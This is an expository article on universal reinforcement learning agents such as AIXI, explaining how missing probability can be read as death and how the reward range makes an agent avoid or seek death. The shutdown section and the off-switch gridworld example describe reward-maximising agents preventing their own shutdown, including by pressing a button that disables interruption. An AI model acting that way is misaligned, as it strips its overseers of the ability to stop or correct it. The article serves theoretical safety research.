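# Death, survival and self-preservation in universal reinforcement learners

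## Universal agents and probabilities that do not sum to one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn to act from rewards. Most work in the field concerns algorithms for particular tasks, such as playing a video game or controlling a robot. Universal artificial intelligence is a smaller body of theory about what an ideal learner would do if it had unlimited computing power and knew almost nothing about its surroundings in advance. Its central object is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weighs every environment that a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them.

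The probabilities that AIXI assigns to what it might see next can add up to less than one. This shortfall comes from computability theory, and for years it had no interpretation in reinforcement learning. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Under this interpretation, it is possible to prove whether such an agent would protect itself or seek its own death. The answers depend on how the agent is set up, what exactly it maximises, and why its probabilities fall short.

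### The interaction loop and the value function

At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a robot as an example. The robot's actions move motors and send data, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

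The history, written h below, is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps every possible history to the next action, and this theory treats the agent as identical to its policy. An environment assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. A percept may depend on everything in the past but not on future actions. Environments may also contain traps, which are situations that no later action can escape. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps, but the theory of universal agents does not.

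Adding up rewards over an endless future can give an infinite total, so the theory discounts them. Each step t carries a fixed weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. The weight that remains from step t onwards is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …

If the weights halve at each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), then Γ_1 is 1, Γ_2 is 1/2 and Γ_3 is 1/4.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, divided by Γ_t. The recursive value function computes it one step at a time. For a policy π in an environment ν, after history h and action a_t,

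V(h a_t) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ ν(e_t | h a_t) × [γ_t r_t + Γ_(t+1) V(h a_t e_t)]

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e_t. For each percept, the bracket adds the reward that arrives now to the value of carrying on with π afterwards. The formula weights that total by the percept's probability. Dividing by Γ_t turns the result into an average reward per step, so an agent certain to receive a reward of 1 for ever has a value of exactly 1.

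Martin and colleagues misprint Γ_t as a sum from step 1 to step t. The sum must run from t onwards, as it does in the 2016 thesis and in the paper by Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of AIXI*. With the halving weights, the printed version gives 7/8 at step 3 instead of 1/4, so an agent certain of a reward of 1 at every step would have a value of 2/7 instead of 1. The misprint does not affect the theorems, because dividing the values of all available actions by the same positive number never changes which action is best.

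### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

Three agents recur in this literature, and they differ only in which environment they plan for. One of them, AIμ, is given the true environment, written μ, from the start and follows the policy with the highest value in it. Because AIμ has nothing to learn, it is useful for separating an agent's goals from its beliefs.

AIξ does not know μ. It starts with a class of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w_ν, with the weights summing to at most one. It then plans against the weighted mixture ξ:

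ξ(e_t | h a_t) = Σ w_ν(h) × ν(e_t | h a_t)

where the sum runs over all candidates. The posterior weight w_ν(h) is the prior weight multiplied by the probability that ν gave to the percepts in h, given the actions in h, and divided by the probability that ξ gave to those same percepts. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose that two candidates start level at 1/2, and that a percept arrives to which the first had given probability 0.9 and the second 0.3. Their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Note that only percepts count as evidence here. The agent's own actions are inputs to the environment, and they move the weights only through what comes back.

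AIXI is the case of AIξ in which the class of environments is as large as the theory allows and the prior favours simplicity. The prior weight of an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a prior weight of about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves the weight. These lengths depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, so there is a family of AIXIs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that some machines are bad choices for AIXI.

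None of these agents is computable. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI by supposing that some computable policy is AIXI's and building an environment to defeat it. The environment simulates the policy, gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the simulation predicts, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to predict correctly that its own policy brings no reward. But this environment is computable, so it has a positive weight in the mixture, and that weight is enough to guarantee that deviating always has at least some fixed positive value. The best policy would therefore have to deviate from itself, which is a contradiction. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a 2010 paper that built a small practical agent along these lines, calls AIXI an "optimality notion" rather than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as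 the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, and considers brute-force approximations more interesting in theory than in practice. Researchers study AIXI for what they can prove about it. AIXI is also idealised in a way that matters for questions about death, because it stands outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, where nothing in the game can overwrite the player's thinking.

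### Semimeasures

An ordinary probability assignment, or measure, divides all of a string's probability among its one-symbol extensions. A semimeasure may leave some of it unassigned. Formally, a semimeasure gives the empty string a probability of at most 1, and every string x at least as much probability as all the one-symbol extensions of x combined.

Suppose an environment has two possible percepts, A and B, and after every history it assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B. The remaining 0.1, which is assigned to no percept, is the semimeasure loss at that step. Because this loss recurs at every step, the environment produces a first percept with probability 0.9, a second with probability 0.81, and a tenth with probability about 0.35.

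When probabilities can sum to less than one, the choice of value function matters, although the two standard definitions agree for proper measures. Hutter's original definition for an infinite lifetime, the iterative one, takes the expected total reward over histories that reach a given step, then takes the limit as that step goes to infinity. Leike and Hutter illustrate the problem with this definition using two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which there are no more percepts. The second gives a reward of 0.01, after which percepts continue forever with zero reward. An agent using the iterative definition chooses the second action, because it counts only rewards in futures that never end. The recursive definition includes every reward the agent receives, so an agent using it chooses the first. Martin and colleagues use the recursive definition. Their results about which actions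 an agent will choose depend on it, but their results about what the agent comes to believe depend only on the mixture and its posterior weights.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a second example of how the recursive function handles missing probability. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that no percept comes back and the interaction stops. With the halving discount weights, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3, because the chance that the interaction is still running also halves at every step.

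### Why AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure

It is difficult to exclude the defective environments and keep only proper measures, because AIXI's candidates are, in effect, programs, and a program can stop producing output. Suppose a machine reads random coin flips and prints symbols. If the first flip is heads, it prints 0 for ever. If it is tails, the machine prints a single 1 and then computes for ever without printing anything more. The string "1" has probability 1/2, but "10" and "11" both have probability 0, so the probabilities of all two-symbol strings sum to only 1/2.

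An observer cannot in general tell such a machine from a slow one, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be about to print again. This is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can solve: deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper measures, so no one can filter out the rest. Approximating the mixture means working through a list of candidates, and the list that can be written down includes the programs that go silent.

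A short argument shows that even a construction that avoids sorting through programs cannot produce a universal measure, at least if the mixture is lower semicomputable. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can output increasing estimates that converge to its value. The program need not indicate how far its current estimate is from that value.

The argument starts from a construction that Hilary Putnam used against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic and that Sterkenburg (2026) restates in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose that a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We can then build a sequence by always choosing as the next symbol one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. A measure is universal for a class if, for each measure in the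 class, it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other measure gives it. A measure that was universal for the computable measures would have to learn every computable sequence, so no computable measure can be universal for them.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that a lower semicomputable semimeasure that is also a measure is computable. This is because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1, so once the rising estimates for those strings total 0.99, no single estimate can be more than 0.01 too low. A universal measure that was lower semicomputable would therefore be computable, which Putnam's construction rules out. If the sums need not reach 1, this error bound no longer holds and the contradiction does not arise. A weighted mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures is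 itself a universal lower semicomputable semimeasure, and AIXI uses the interactive version of that mixture.

This impossibility holds only if the mixture must be lower semicomputable, meaning approximable from below. Sterkenburg points out that the predictions derived from the mixture are not themselves lower semicomputable, and asks why someone willing to give up computability should not use the plain mixture over all computable measures. That mixture is also incomputable, but its probabilities sum to one. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because semimeasures are needed for this particular kind of approximability and not for universal prediction as such.

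### Normalisation

There is also a standard way to repair a semimeasure after the fact. Solomonoff normalisation, named after Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction in the 1960s, rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one:

ν_norm(e_t | h a_t) = ν(e_t | h a_t) / Σ ν(e | h a_t)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all percepts e. In the example with percepts A and B, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The ratio between them stays at two to one and the missing tenth disappears. The formula works only where at least one percept has positive probability, since otherwise it divides zero by zero.

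*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the normalised version of Solomonoff's mixture is still universal and predicts just as well as the original. However, the normalised version can no longer be approximated from below. A program can still produce estimates that converge on the right values, but they may rise and fall along the way.

Normalisation can make a large difference for an agent that acts. In the environment with the two rewarded actions, it turns action 2 into a guaranteed reward of 2 at every step. The value of action 2 rises from 2/3 to 2, which makes it the better choice. The normalised true environment, μ_norm, appears again in the theorems about what AIXI comes to believe.

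### Learning only along the path taken

AIξ's beliefs improve with experience, in a limited sense. If the true environment μ is a proper measure and belongs to the agent's class, then for any policy the agent follows, the value that ξ assigns to that policy converges with probability one to its true value in μ. The proof relies on μ having a positive prior weight. The mixture always gives a sequence of percepts at least that weight times its true probability, so its forecasts cannot stay wrong forever about what the agent keeps observing.

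The guarantee holds on-sequence, for the actions the agent takes, but not off-sequence, for actions it could have taken but did not. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Once the agent pulls the right lever, it receives 1 at every step in environment A and 0 at every step in environment B, whatever it does next. The agent starts with a weight of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, so pulling right has an expected value of 0.4 per step, and it pulls left instead. The left lever gives the same reward in both environments, so the weights do not change and the agent pulls left at every later step. Its forecasts of the rewards it receives are perfect, but if A is the true environment, it forgoes half of the available reward for ever and never receives a percept that would reveal this.

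## How missing probability becomes a chance of death

The recursive value function counts every reward that arrives before an environment stops producing percepts, but it doesn't specify how to interpret such a stop. Leike and Hutter say informally that the environment has "ended", and they decline to debate whether a real environment could have a nonzero probability of ending. Martin and colleagues call the same event the agent's death, because an agent that receives no further percept never acts again.

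In the slides for their conference talk, *Death & Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give two reasons for defining death from the agent's point of view: an objective definition is difficult even for biological organisms, and they want to understand how an agent would reason about its own death. Their definitions therefore mention only actions and percepts, not hardware or power supplies.

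### Death as semimeasure loss

Under the first definition, the probability of death at step t is the semimeasure loss at that step. For an environment μ, a history h and an action a_t,

L_μ(h a_t) = 1 − Σ μ(e_t | h a_t)

where the sum runs over all possible percepts. The agent dies at time t if μ produces no percept e_t after h and a_t, and L_μ(h a_t) is the probability that this happens.

The word "death" fits because an agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions. A policy is defined only for the empty history at the start and for histories that end in a percept. Once the agent has acted, the history ends in an action, so the policy specifies nothing more until the next percept arrives. A broken camera does not have this effect, because a black image with a reward of 0 is still a percept, and the agent can respond to it.

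As a running example, suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, the environment shows a green light with probability 0.5 and a red light with probability 0.3. Green comes with a reward of 0.6 and red with a reward of 1. The semimeasure loss is 0.2 at each step.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this reading is mathematically consistent. They add finite histories, which stop, to the set of infinite ones. For a given policy, exactly one ordinary probability measure on this larger set fits the semimeasure, meaning that the semimeasure's value for a string equals the total probability of all histories that begin with that string. In the example, the probability that the history stops after a single green light is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Missing probability can therefore always be read as a chance of stopping, though Wyeth and Hutter have doubts about whether it should be.

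The definition does not distinguish a fault that destroys only the agent from a catastrophe that ends its whole universe, because in both cases the history stops growing.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter allow a policy to be a semimeasure too. If a policy's action probabilities sum to less than one, the missing probability is the chance that the agent produces no action and the interaction breaks down. The policies in the 2016 paper always produce an action, so every death in it comes from the environment.

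### Which risks a semimeasure can represent

Martin and colleagues state that for any sequence of death probabilities there are infinitely many semimeasures with exactly those losses. They do not spell out the construction, but it is short. Start from any proper measure ρ, in which the agent is certain to survive, and choose a death probability d_t for each step. Then multiply all of ρ's percept probabilities at step t by 1 − d_t:

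μ(e_t | h a_t) = (1 − d_t) × ρ(e_t | h a_t)

The probabilities in ρ sum to one, so those in μ sum to 1 − d_t, and the loss is d_t. The two-light environment comes from a measure that gives green a probability of 0.625 and red 0.375, with d_t always equal to 0.2. A different starting measure with the same d_t would give a different environment with the same risks of death. d_t can also depend on the history and the latest action, so that one action is safe and another fatal.

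The probability of death at step t, d_t, can follow very different patterns. If d_t is always 0.2, the agent's chance of still being alive shrinks towards zero. If d_t is t/10, the risk rises at each step, as in ageing, and the agent cannot survive the tenth step. If d_t is 1/(t+1)², the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The agent is then in some danger at every step, but its probability of surviving n steps is (n+2)/(2n+2), which approaches one half as n grows, so it has an even chance of living for ever.

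AIXI's class contains only the lower semicomputable semimeasures. It includes an environment for every computable sequence of death probabilities, but it must leave out some sequences that no program can generate, because the class is countable and the set of all possible sequences is not.

### Death as a state

The second definition is closer to the way engineers usually model failure. Much of reinforcement learning uses Markov decision processes, in which the environment is always in one of a set of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A designer can add a state that every action leads back to, so an agent that enters it never leaves.

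The theory of universal agents uses histories rather than states, so Martin and colleagues define the death-state by the percepts the agent receives. They choose a death-percept e^d, made of an observation o^d and a reward r^d. The agent is in the death-state at time t if the environment is certain to return e^d at that step and at every later one, whatever the agent does. The agent dies at time t if it is in the death-state at t but was not at t − 1.

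The choice of o^d does not matter, since no observation can help an agent whose actions have no effect. But r^d determines how good or bad dying is compared with the alternatives.

An environment might contain death under both definitions, with a death-state and also, after some histories, a chance of returning no percept. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues show how to convert semimeasure loss into a death-state without changing the value of any policy. An alternative would be to admit only environments whose probabilities sum to one.

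### Building the equivalent environment

For any environment μ, the equivalent death-state environment μ′ has the same percepts plus a death-percept, whose reward is 0. While the agent is alive, each ordinary percept keeps its probability from μ, and the death-percept gets all of the missing probability. Once the death-percept has appeared, it has probability 1 at every later step. In the example with the two lights, the probabilities at each step are as follows:

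| Percept | Reward | In μ | In μ′, while alive | In μ′, after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red light | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Death-percept | 0 | none | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns each sum to 1, so μ′ is a proper measure, with no semimeasure loss. It keeps the risk and assigns it to a separate percept, whereas normalisation would remove the risk by raising green to 0.625 and red to 0.375.

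The death-percept must be outside the original set of percepts. If it were a black image with a reward of 0, and the agent also saw black images when driving through tunnels, the rule that the death-percept repeats forever would make every tunnel fatal in μ′, which would no longer match μ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly assigns the missing probability to a symbol outside the original alphabet. That is enough to complete a single probability distribution, but calculating the value of a policy also requires the symbol's reward and what follows it. The 2016 construction specifies both.

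Strictly by the definition, the agent in μ′ dies one step later than the agent in μ. A death-state requires the death-percept to be certain, but just before a random death at step t its probability is only 0.2, so the agent is not in a death-state until step t + 1. The rewards and values are the same in both environments.

### Why every policy keeps its value

Theorem 5 in Martin and colleagues states that every policy has the same value in μ as in μ′, after any history in which the agent is still alive. The proof uses the value function written out as a sum over future steps instead of one step at a time:

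V(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ γ_k × (expected reward at step k)

where k runs from t onwards. To find the expected reward at step k, take every sequence of percepts that could arrive from step t to step k, multiply its probability by the reward at its end, and add up the results.

In μ′, these sequences fall into two groups. Some contain only ordinary percepts. The policy responds to them with the same actions in both environments, and each percept has the same probability in both, so these sequences contribute the same expected reward as they do in μ. The others contain a death-percept. Because the death-percept repeats forever once it appears, any such sequence with positive probability also ends in one, so its reward at step k is 0 and it contributes nothing. The expected reward at step k is therefore the same in both environments. Since this holds for every k, the two values are equal.

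At this point, the printed proof mistakenly replaces μ′ with μ for sequences that end in the death-percept, which is outside the set of percepts to which μ assigns probabilities. The terms for these sequences are all multiplied by a reward of 0, so the error doesn't affect the result.

The two lights give a quick check. With discount weights that halve at every step, the current reward always carries half of the remaining weight and the future carries the other half. The expected reward at a step that the agent begins alive is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. In μ, the value V therefore satisfies

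V = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 × V

which gives V = 0.5. In μ′ there is one more possibility, death with probability 0.2, but it adds a reward of 0 now and a value of 0 afterwards. The equation is unchanged, and so is its solution.

If every policy has the same value in both environments, the best policies are the same too, so AIμ behaves identically in μ and μ′ for as long as it lives, provided that it breaks ties in the same way. The proof assumes only that μ is a semimeasure, so it also covers AIXI, which plans against the mixture ξ. When the posterior weights sum to one, the semimeasure loss of ξ is the weighted average of the losses of the candidate environments. Suppose AIXI gives a weight of 0.25 to environments in which its next action has a 0.2 chance of killing it, and the rest to environments in which the action is safe. It then estimates its chance of dying as 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and plans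 as if it would enter a death-state with that probability.

Theorem 5 depends on the recursive value function. The two kinds of death would not be equivalent for an agent that used the iterative definition, which Leike and Hutter describe as conditioning on surviving forever. In μ, the environment with the two lights, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so the iterative value of every policy is 0. In μ′ no history ends, and both definitions give 0.5.

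### The implicit reward of zero

The zero comes from the way the value function adds up rewards. The sum has one term for each percept that might arrive and no term for the case where none arrives, which has the same effect as adding zero for that case. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0 at every step forever, although that number appears nowhere in the agent or in its model of the environment. Whether this makes death attractive depends on the rewards available in life, so adding a constant to all of those rewards can change what the agent chooses.

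Martin and colleagues also conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. AIXI's choices would still depend on the risk of death even if the environment models it favours had no variable for it. The models only need a tendency to stop producing percepts after some actions. Whether AIXI would ever come to expect percepts to stop when its own hardware is destroyed is a separate question.

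They also argue that because two different-looking definitions agree, we should be more confident that both capture something general about death. This seems too strong, because they chose a reward of 0 for the death-percept, and the definitions would disagree under any other reward. If the reward were d, the value in the example with the lights would be 0.5 + d/3, where the third is the share of the discount weight that falls, on average, on steps from the moment of death onwards.

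For the same reason, the problem of two kinds of death in one environment partly remains. An environment could have a death-state that pays 0.5 for ever and another action after which there is a chance that no percept comes back. An agent would treat these as different outcomes and much prefer the death-state.

A designer who wants semimeasure loss to have a value other than zero must specify that value. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised agents allow this by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history. If some histories are finite, the designer must decide what value to give them. Using the recursive value function amounts to counting only the rewards the agent had received when the interaction stopped. The designer could instead add d times the total discount weight of the steps that never happened, which gives the same values as a death-state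 with a reward of d.

A fixed penalty for every death, however late, would be harder to justify mathematically. Wyeth and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists requires a continuous utility function, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they first differ very late. Under a fixed penalty, the utility of a history that stops after a billion steps would still be lower, by the full penalty, than that of one that continues forever, so the proof would not apply.

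### Ending, pausing and continuing with a fixed reward

People use the phrase "switching a machine off" for situations that this theory treats quite differently from one another. An agent that receives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever has a value of 0.6 under the halving weights. Now suppose that someone is certain to switch it off just after its next percept.

Semimeasure loss occurs when no percept ever arrives again. The agent collects one last reward of 0.6, which carries half of the discount weight, so the agent's value is 0.3.

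If someone later switches the machine back on, and the agent then receives the percept it would have received anyway, its value remains 0.6. The theory counts time in interaction cycles, so a pause between two cycles does not appear in the history, whether it lasts a millisecond or a century. A commenter in the forum discussion *failures of an embodied aixi* makes this point about AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. The agent can still lose value if the world changes during the pause, for instance because the person who was giving out the rewards has gone, but that loss comes from lower rewards rather than from the pause itself.

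A shutdown that may be permanent falls between these cases. If the machine has a 0.9 chance of coming back on, the loss at the step after the shutdown is 0.1, and the agent's value is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. The shutdown lowers this agent's value only because it might never be reversed.

The percepts might also continue with a fixed reward c that the agent can no longer influence. This is a death-state, and the percept probabilities still sum to one. A machine disconnected from its motors would be in this state if it still received camera images and a constant reward. The agent's value is 0.3 + c/2. When c is 0, the value is 0.3, the same as if the percepts had ended. When c is 0.6, being switched off does not lower the agent's value. When c is 1, the value is 0.8, so the agent would do better switched off than on.

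Shutdown is also related to reward in practical reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, considers an agent that receives a return of 0 if it is shut down. The agent can get a higher return by preventing shutdown if it expects a positive return from continuing, or by causing shutdown if it expects a negative one. The paper explicitly assumes the return of 0, whereas for a universal agent it follows from the missing percepts.

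The same work extends the problem to any mechanism that interrupts an agent and overrides its actions. In its off-switch environment, an agent must cross a narrow warehouse corridor, where one tile has a 50% chance of interrupting it to prevent a collision with workers. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, and an agent that maximizes reward presses it. Overriding an agent's actions does not in itself stop its percepts, so this kind of interruption need not involve any semimeasure loss. How much reward the agent could lose then depends on the rewards it receives while something else controls its actions.

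## How the reward range decides between avoiding and seeking death

Death counts as a reward of 0 at every later step, so shifting the range of the other rewards can turn death from a loss into a gain. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment. A shift can affect AIμ's behaviour only through the missing probability in μ.

### Certain death

Suppose that after some history h, μ assigns probability 0 to every percept that could follow an available action a′. The semimeasure loss is then 1, so an agent that takes a′ is certain to die at once. Martin and colleagues call such an action suicidal. They assume that rewards are bounded. They also assume that after any history at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise, they say, the agent has no interesting decision to make.

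A suicidal action a′ has a value of exactly 0 (Lemma 6). The recursive value function weights every term by the probability of a percept, and these probabilities are all 0 after a′, so the sum is 0 whatever the reward range is.

By Theorem 7, AIμ will not take a suicidal action a′ if rewards are non-negative. The value of a′ is 0, and by assumption some other action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, because a sum of non-negative rewards cannot be negative. AIμ always chooses an action with the highest value, so it does not choose a′.

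If all rewards are negative, AIμ will take a suicidal action a′ whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Any other action has some chance of returning a percept, which brings a negative reward, and later rewards can't offset it because they are negative too. Every other action therefore has a value below 0, while a′ has a value of 0.

For example, suppose an agent can either do nothing and receive a reward of 0.3 at every step, or press a button that ends the interaction. Doing nothing has a value of 0.3 and pressing the button has a value of 0, so the agent doesn't press it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, doing nothing has a value of −0.7 while pressing the button still has a value of 0, so the agent presses it.

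Martin and colleagues introduce Theorem 8 as a result about non-positive rewards, but they state and prove it for negative ones. The difference matters if a third action lets the agent rest with a reward of 0 for ever. Resting and dying then have the same value, so the agent may do either, depending on how it breaks ties. The range they use for the death-seeking agent, −1 to 0, allows such ties because it includes 0, although no outcome in that range is better than death.

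Theorem 7 also covers only immediate death. Leike and Hutter's two-action environment has no negative rewards, yet an agent using the recursive value function chooses the action that gives a reward of 1 and is followed by certain death one step later. This is consistent with the theorem because the action returns a percept before the interaction ends.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The two theorems compare ranges on either side of zero. The effect of a shift of any size can be derived from the recursive value function, although Martin and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. The value of a policy is the discounted sum, divided by Γ_t, of its expected rewards at each step k from t onwards. Now add a constant c to every reward. Each possible sequence of percepts up to step k contributes an extra c times its probability, so the expected reward at step k rises by c × p_k, where p_k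 is the total probability of all these sequences. This is the probability that the agent is still alive to receive a percept at step k. The new value is therefore

V_c(h) = V(h) + c × T(h), where T(h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ γ_k p_k

T(h) is the policy's expected discounted lifetime. It is 0 if the agent is certain to die at once and 1 if it is certain to live forever. Because of the discount weights, T(h) depends mostly on survival in the near future. With weights that halve at every step, T(h) is about 0.999 for an agent that is certain to receive ten more percepts and then die.

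If μ is a proper measure, every p_k is 1, so T is 1 for every policy. The shift then adds the same c to every policy's value and cannot change which is highest. This is why most of reinforcement learning can treat the zero point of the reward scale as arbitrary. If μ is a semimeasure, T can differ between policies, and c acts as a weight on staying alive. A positive c favours policies with longer expected lifetimes, and a negative c favours policies with shorter ones.

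We can check this in the environment with the two lights, where the agent has a 0.2 chance of dying at each step. Its expected discounted lifetime satisfies T = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8 × T, so T is 2/3. Subtracting 1 from each reward should therefore lower the value of living there from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2/3 = −1/6. Calculating the value directly gives the same answer. The green light now has a reward of −0.4 and the red light 0, so V = ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 0.8 × V, and V = −1/6. If this agent also had a button that ended the interaction, the shift would lead it to press the button.

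Multiplying every reward by a positive number a has no such effect, because it turns V into aV for every policy and leaves the value of death at 0. If the designer multiplies by a and then adds b, the new value is aV + bT, which ranks policies in the same order as V + (b/a)T. The effect on the ranking therefore depends only on the ratio b/a. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 can switch an agent from avoiding death to seeking it, but the same subtraction usually changes little when rewards range from 0 to 100.

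Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, use a slot machine to illustrate the role of termination. A player should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should quit at once if it always pays between −1 and 0. If the player could not quit, subtracting a dollar from every payment would not change the best way to play.

The formula also applies to AIXI, with the mixture ξ in place of μ. Theorems 7 and 8 never apply directly to AIXI because it never considers death certain. Its class always contains an environment that fits the history and returns another percept whatever the agent does next. But ξ also contains environments that stop, so it always has some semimeasure loss, even when the real environment has none. Shifting the rewards can therefore change AIXI's choices even when there is no real risk of death. The size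 of this effect depends on how likely AIXI believes death to be.

Martin and colleagues write that the reward range, in a certain sense, parameterises a universal agent's drive for self-preservation, and they suggest that designers might use it as a safety mechanism. The formula defines this parameter more precisely as the position of the rewards relative to zero, in proportion to their spread. It can vary continuously.

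### Risky choices

Few real decisions make death certain, but most actions carry some risk of it, and a positive reward range protects against this risk much less than Theorem 7 might suggest. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", for example, action 1 gives a safe reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a one-half chance of death.

With the halving discount weights, always choosing action 1 had a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 had a value of 2/3. The lifetime T is 1 with action 1. With action 2, the probability of being alive halves at every step, as the weights do, so T is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Adding c to both rewards changes the values to 1 + c and 2/3 + c/3. These are equal at c = −1/2, and action 2 is better when c is lower. We only need to compare these two policies because the agent faces the same choice at every step it survives.

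| Shift c | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 2 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 2 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | 2 |

With a shift of −0.75, both rewards are still positive. Theorem 7 would guarantee that this agent avoids certain immediate death, but the agent accepts a 50% risk of death at every step. Its chance of surviving ten steps is about one in a thousand. It does not seek death, since any life in this environment is worth more to it than death. But the safe life is worth so little that a short life with larger rewards has a higher value.

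The value of c at which the agent's choice changes depends on how patient the agent is. If each discount weight is g times the one before, the same calculation gives a threshold of c = −g. With g = 0.99, the agent switches to action 2 only when the safe reward falls below 0.01. A more patient agent has more to lose by dying because more of its total discount weight lies in the future.

A more patient agent is no safer when it has to take the risk only once. Suppose one action gives a safe reward of 0.1 at every step forever. Another has a 0.8 chance of killing the agent at once, but if the agent survives, it receives 1 at every step forever. However the agent discounts the future, the safe action has a value of 0.1 and the dangerous one 0.2. With rewards in the standard range of 0 to 1, the agent therefore accepts an 80% risk of immediate death. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the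 values become 1.1 and 0.4, and the agent chooses safety. Any shift above 0.125 is enough to prevent the gamble.

A simple bound shows how far above zero rewards must be to rule out gambles like this one. Suppose all rewards lie between c and c + 1, with c positive. A policy with expected discounted lifetime T then has a value between cT and (c + 1)T. The policy with the longest possible lifetime, T_max, has a value of at least c × T_max, so a policy whose lifetime is below c/(c + 1) of T_max cannot be the best one. With rewards between 1 and 2, the agent will give up at most half of its available lifetime, and with rewards between 9 and 10, at most a tenth. When c is 0, the bound rules out no policy. Rewards between 0 and 1, the usual choice in this literature, are therefore just enough to make an agent avoid certain immediate death.

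Theorem 8 does not extend to risky choices either. Suppose a safe action leads to a reward of −0.1 forever, and another action has a one-half chance of killing the agent at once and otherwise leads to a reward of −1 forever. Their values are −0.1 and −0.5, so an agent whose rewards are all negative prefers the safe action. It would prefer certain death to both, but a one-half chance of death does not make up for the much lower rewards it receives if it survives.

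### Rewards of both signs

Many tasks include both rewards and penalties, and neither theorem covers them. Lemma 6 still holds, so the agent takes an action that leads to certain death if every other action has a negative value, and refuses it if some action has a positive value. Assuming that some action has a value other than 0 is no longer enough to determine whether the agent seeks or avoids death, because that value may be positive or negative.

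The agent chooses according to the value of its whole future, so it may stay alive even if the next reward is negative. Suppose the discount weights halve at each step, the next reward is −0.4 and all later rewards are 0.6. Living has a value of −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the agent stays alive. If the bad period lasts two steps, the value is −0.3 + 0.15 = −0.15, and the agent takes a suicidal action if it has one. A sufficiently patient agent with the same rewards would stay alive. Martin and colleagues open their paper with David Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune may make life worse than annihilation. With a mixed reward range, this can be true of some lives and not others.

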